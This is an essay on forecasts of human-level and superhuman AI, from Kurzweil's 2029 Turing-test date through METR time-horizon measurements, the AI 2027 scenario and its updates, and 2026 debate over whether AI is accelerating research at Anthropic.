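Kurzweil's most famous forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029, is largely about software. In 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were still objecting that nobody had any idea how to build such a machine. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a human character. The test in Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor is much longer and harder, but 2029 is now a common forecast, and some forecasters consider it late. Kurzweil deserves credit for his forecast, even though he expected researchers to build such a machine by copying the brain.

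### Do people expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Critics often suspect that forecasters place the event just early enough to live to see it. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers predicted the breakthrough would come around the time they turned seventy.

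In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that forecasters tend to choose dates shortly before their own expected deaths. They compared each date with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy and did not find this pattern. Kurzweil's own dates fit the law only if he lives longer than average, which he intends to do.

The study found instead that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. That is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will check. A forecaster might also honestly give that range for a problem that looks solvable but has no known solution, so the pattern doesn't prove bad faith.

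Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore doesn't support the often-repeated claim that AI experts forecast no better than laypeople.

The history of particular forecasts gives better grounds for doubting experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. Its organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, and his outer limit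 of 2030 is four years away.

### How long a task can AI systems finish?

Since 2025 many forecasters have relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's 50 percent horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tests, ranging from one-second jobs to research problems that take a person eight hours. This let METR plot systems as different as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on one chart.

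*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 3.3 hours by February 2026, and doubling every three to five months would have raised it to between 5 and 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This was nearly four times what the seven-month estimate implied, while the faster estimate was about right.

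Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the tests. METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

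METR then had too few long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, and METR reported in February 2026 that even the larger set was nearly too easy for the best systems. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 61 hours. When Metavert read METR's data in October, the last logged update was from 8 May.

Progress also looks slower to someone who needs reliable results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.9 hours for 50 percent success, and the next version more than doubled that in three months. But the horizon for 80 percent success rose only from 49 to 70 minutes.

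### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Many of its predictions are numerical, which makes them much easier to score than Kurzweil's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected in one year takes about 18 months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have made their forecasts look better, at 75 percent, but they thought this a worse indicator. With data up to July 2026, they raised their original figure to about 75 percent.

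Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts a great deal within a year. They define an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of new measurements and partly because he now judged that such a system would need an 80 percent horizon of one year, not three. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that judgment alone brings the date about six months closer. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

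Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI already makes progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

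They now put the speed-up AI gives researchers five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July progress across a wide range of measures was behind it. Forecasters known for expecting fast progress had therefore overestimated most kinds of progress but underestimated how much AI would help researchers, which mattered most to them.

### Why current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050

Other groups expect human-level AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has separate questions about weak and strong general AI.

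| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best human ones | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests done on a computer | August 2028 | None |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | None |
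| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

These dates are for different events. A machine could do AI research brilliantly in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or social worker, and falling short in just one such occupation would be enough to delay the event that the institute's panel forecast. A machine that does well in all those occupations might still be unable to build a model car.

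Both forecasts also depend on conditions that may not hold. The institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that such AI will exist before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Someone who held both views would give it a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's condition could fail because of the forecast itself. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in development, and if governments agreed to one, the superhuman researcher would not arrive in 2027.

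The forecasters also answered at different times. The panel gave its dates in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Its members may have changed their minds since then, as the AI Futures Project did.

Definitions and timing probably don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's. Its members give this a 35 to 65 percent chance of happening before 2028. They have seen much the same published test results as everyone else. Those results have followed a trend closely enough to be predicted a year ahead within a factor of a few. But the trend doesn't show what level of performance is enough to replace a researcher, or whether progress will speed up once AI does the research.

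### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

During 2026, researchers and commentators argued about whether I. J. Good's feedback loop had begun. In September, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Ramez Naam argued the opposite that month. According to the economist Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam said that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement would be harder than the last and need far more computing and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

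METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) weakened the last of these points. From August to October, METR staff examined unpublished data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. The report includes an estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes this estimate in full. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

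There are several reasons for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could help others go faster.

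Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling for the whole company. Suppose that 55 percent of the time a project takes is work that AI does 12 times faster, and the other 45 percent is waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes

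0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the time it took before, so it goes twice as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes. Patel expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it thinks ten times faster and never stops. In the example, replacing 12 with 50 raises the overall speed only from 2.0 to 2.2. For a much larger gain, AI would have to make the experiments faster or reduce the number that researchers need. Patel thinks it will, because AI research, like mathematics, has answers that software can check.

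Naam replied to METR and others in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used data on tasks that employees actually gave to AI systems. With an 80 percent success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he corrected OpenAI's figure for badly specified tasks. Benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam grants that exponential growth would soon close such a gap, but finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

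This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much ordinary work AI can do alone. Whether it measures progress is less clear, because employees may give a better system harder tasks, and its success rate could then stay flat while its ability grows. METR also learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that fails at long tasks can still save a lot of time on short ones.

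Faster progress also doesn't amount to an explosion unless it keeps accelerating. If AI doubles the speed of progress and the speed then stays constant, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the speed keeps doubling every year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old pace, three years bring 14 years' worth. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As Smith says, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

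### "The Singularity has been postponed"

On 19 October the Australian economist John Quiggin reposted *Singularity draft review*, his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book from the same year, as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026). Its subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The comparison fits the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, but not more recent ones. Kurzweil's date was 30 years away in 1999 and is now three years away, and Kokotajlo's forecasts moved closer by more than a year during 2026.

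Quiggin's more serious point is that progress in computing can leave much of life unchanged. Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, although he could have downloaded shelves of other books in minutes. Americans were also spending more time in their cars than they had a generation earlier. He thought Kurzweil either ignored such facts or assumed that future inventions would make them irrelevant.

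In a second post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he turned this into a question about demand. When computing gets 1 percent cheaper, the elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which people increase the amount they buy. If it is exactly 1, total spending on computing stays the same however far the price falls. If the price p falls and the elasticity is ε, spending is proportional to

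p^(1 − ε)

If computing becomes a million times cheaper, spending on it falls to about a sixteenth of its old level with a price elasticity of demand of 0.8, but grows about sixteenfold with an elasticity of 1.2. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has hardly changed. Kurzweil's price curve could therefore continue for many years without computing coming to dominate the economy.

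Quiggin thinks that superintelligent agents, if they become real, would increase AI's share until AI took over. Otherwise, he expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change others little, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. At the end of November he found the second outcome slightly more plausible, but added that "no one can tell for sure".
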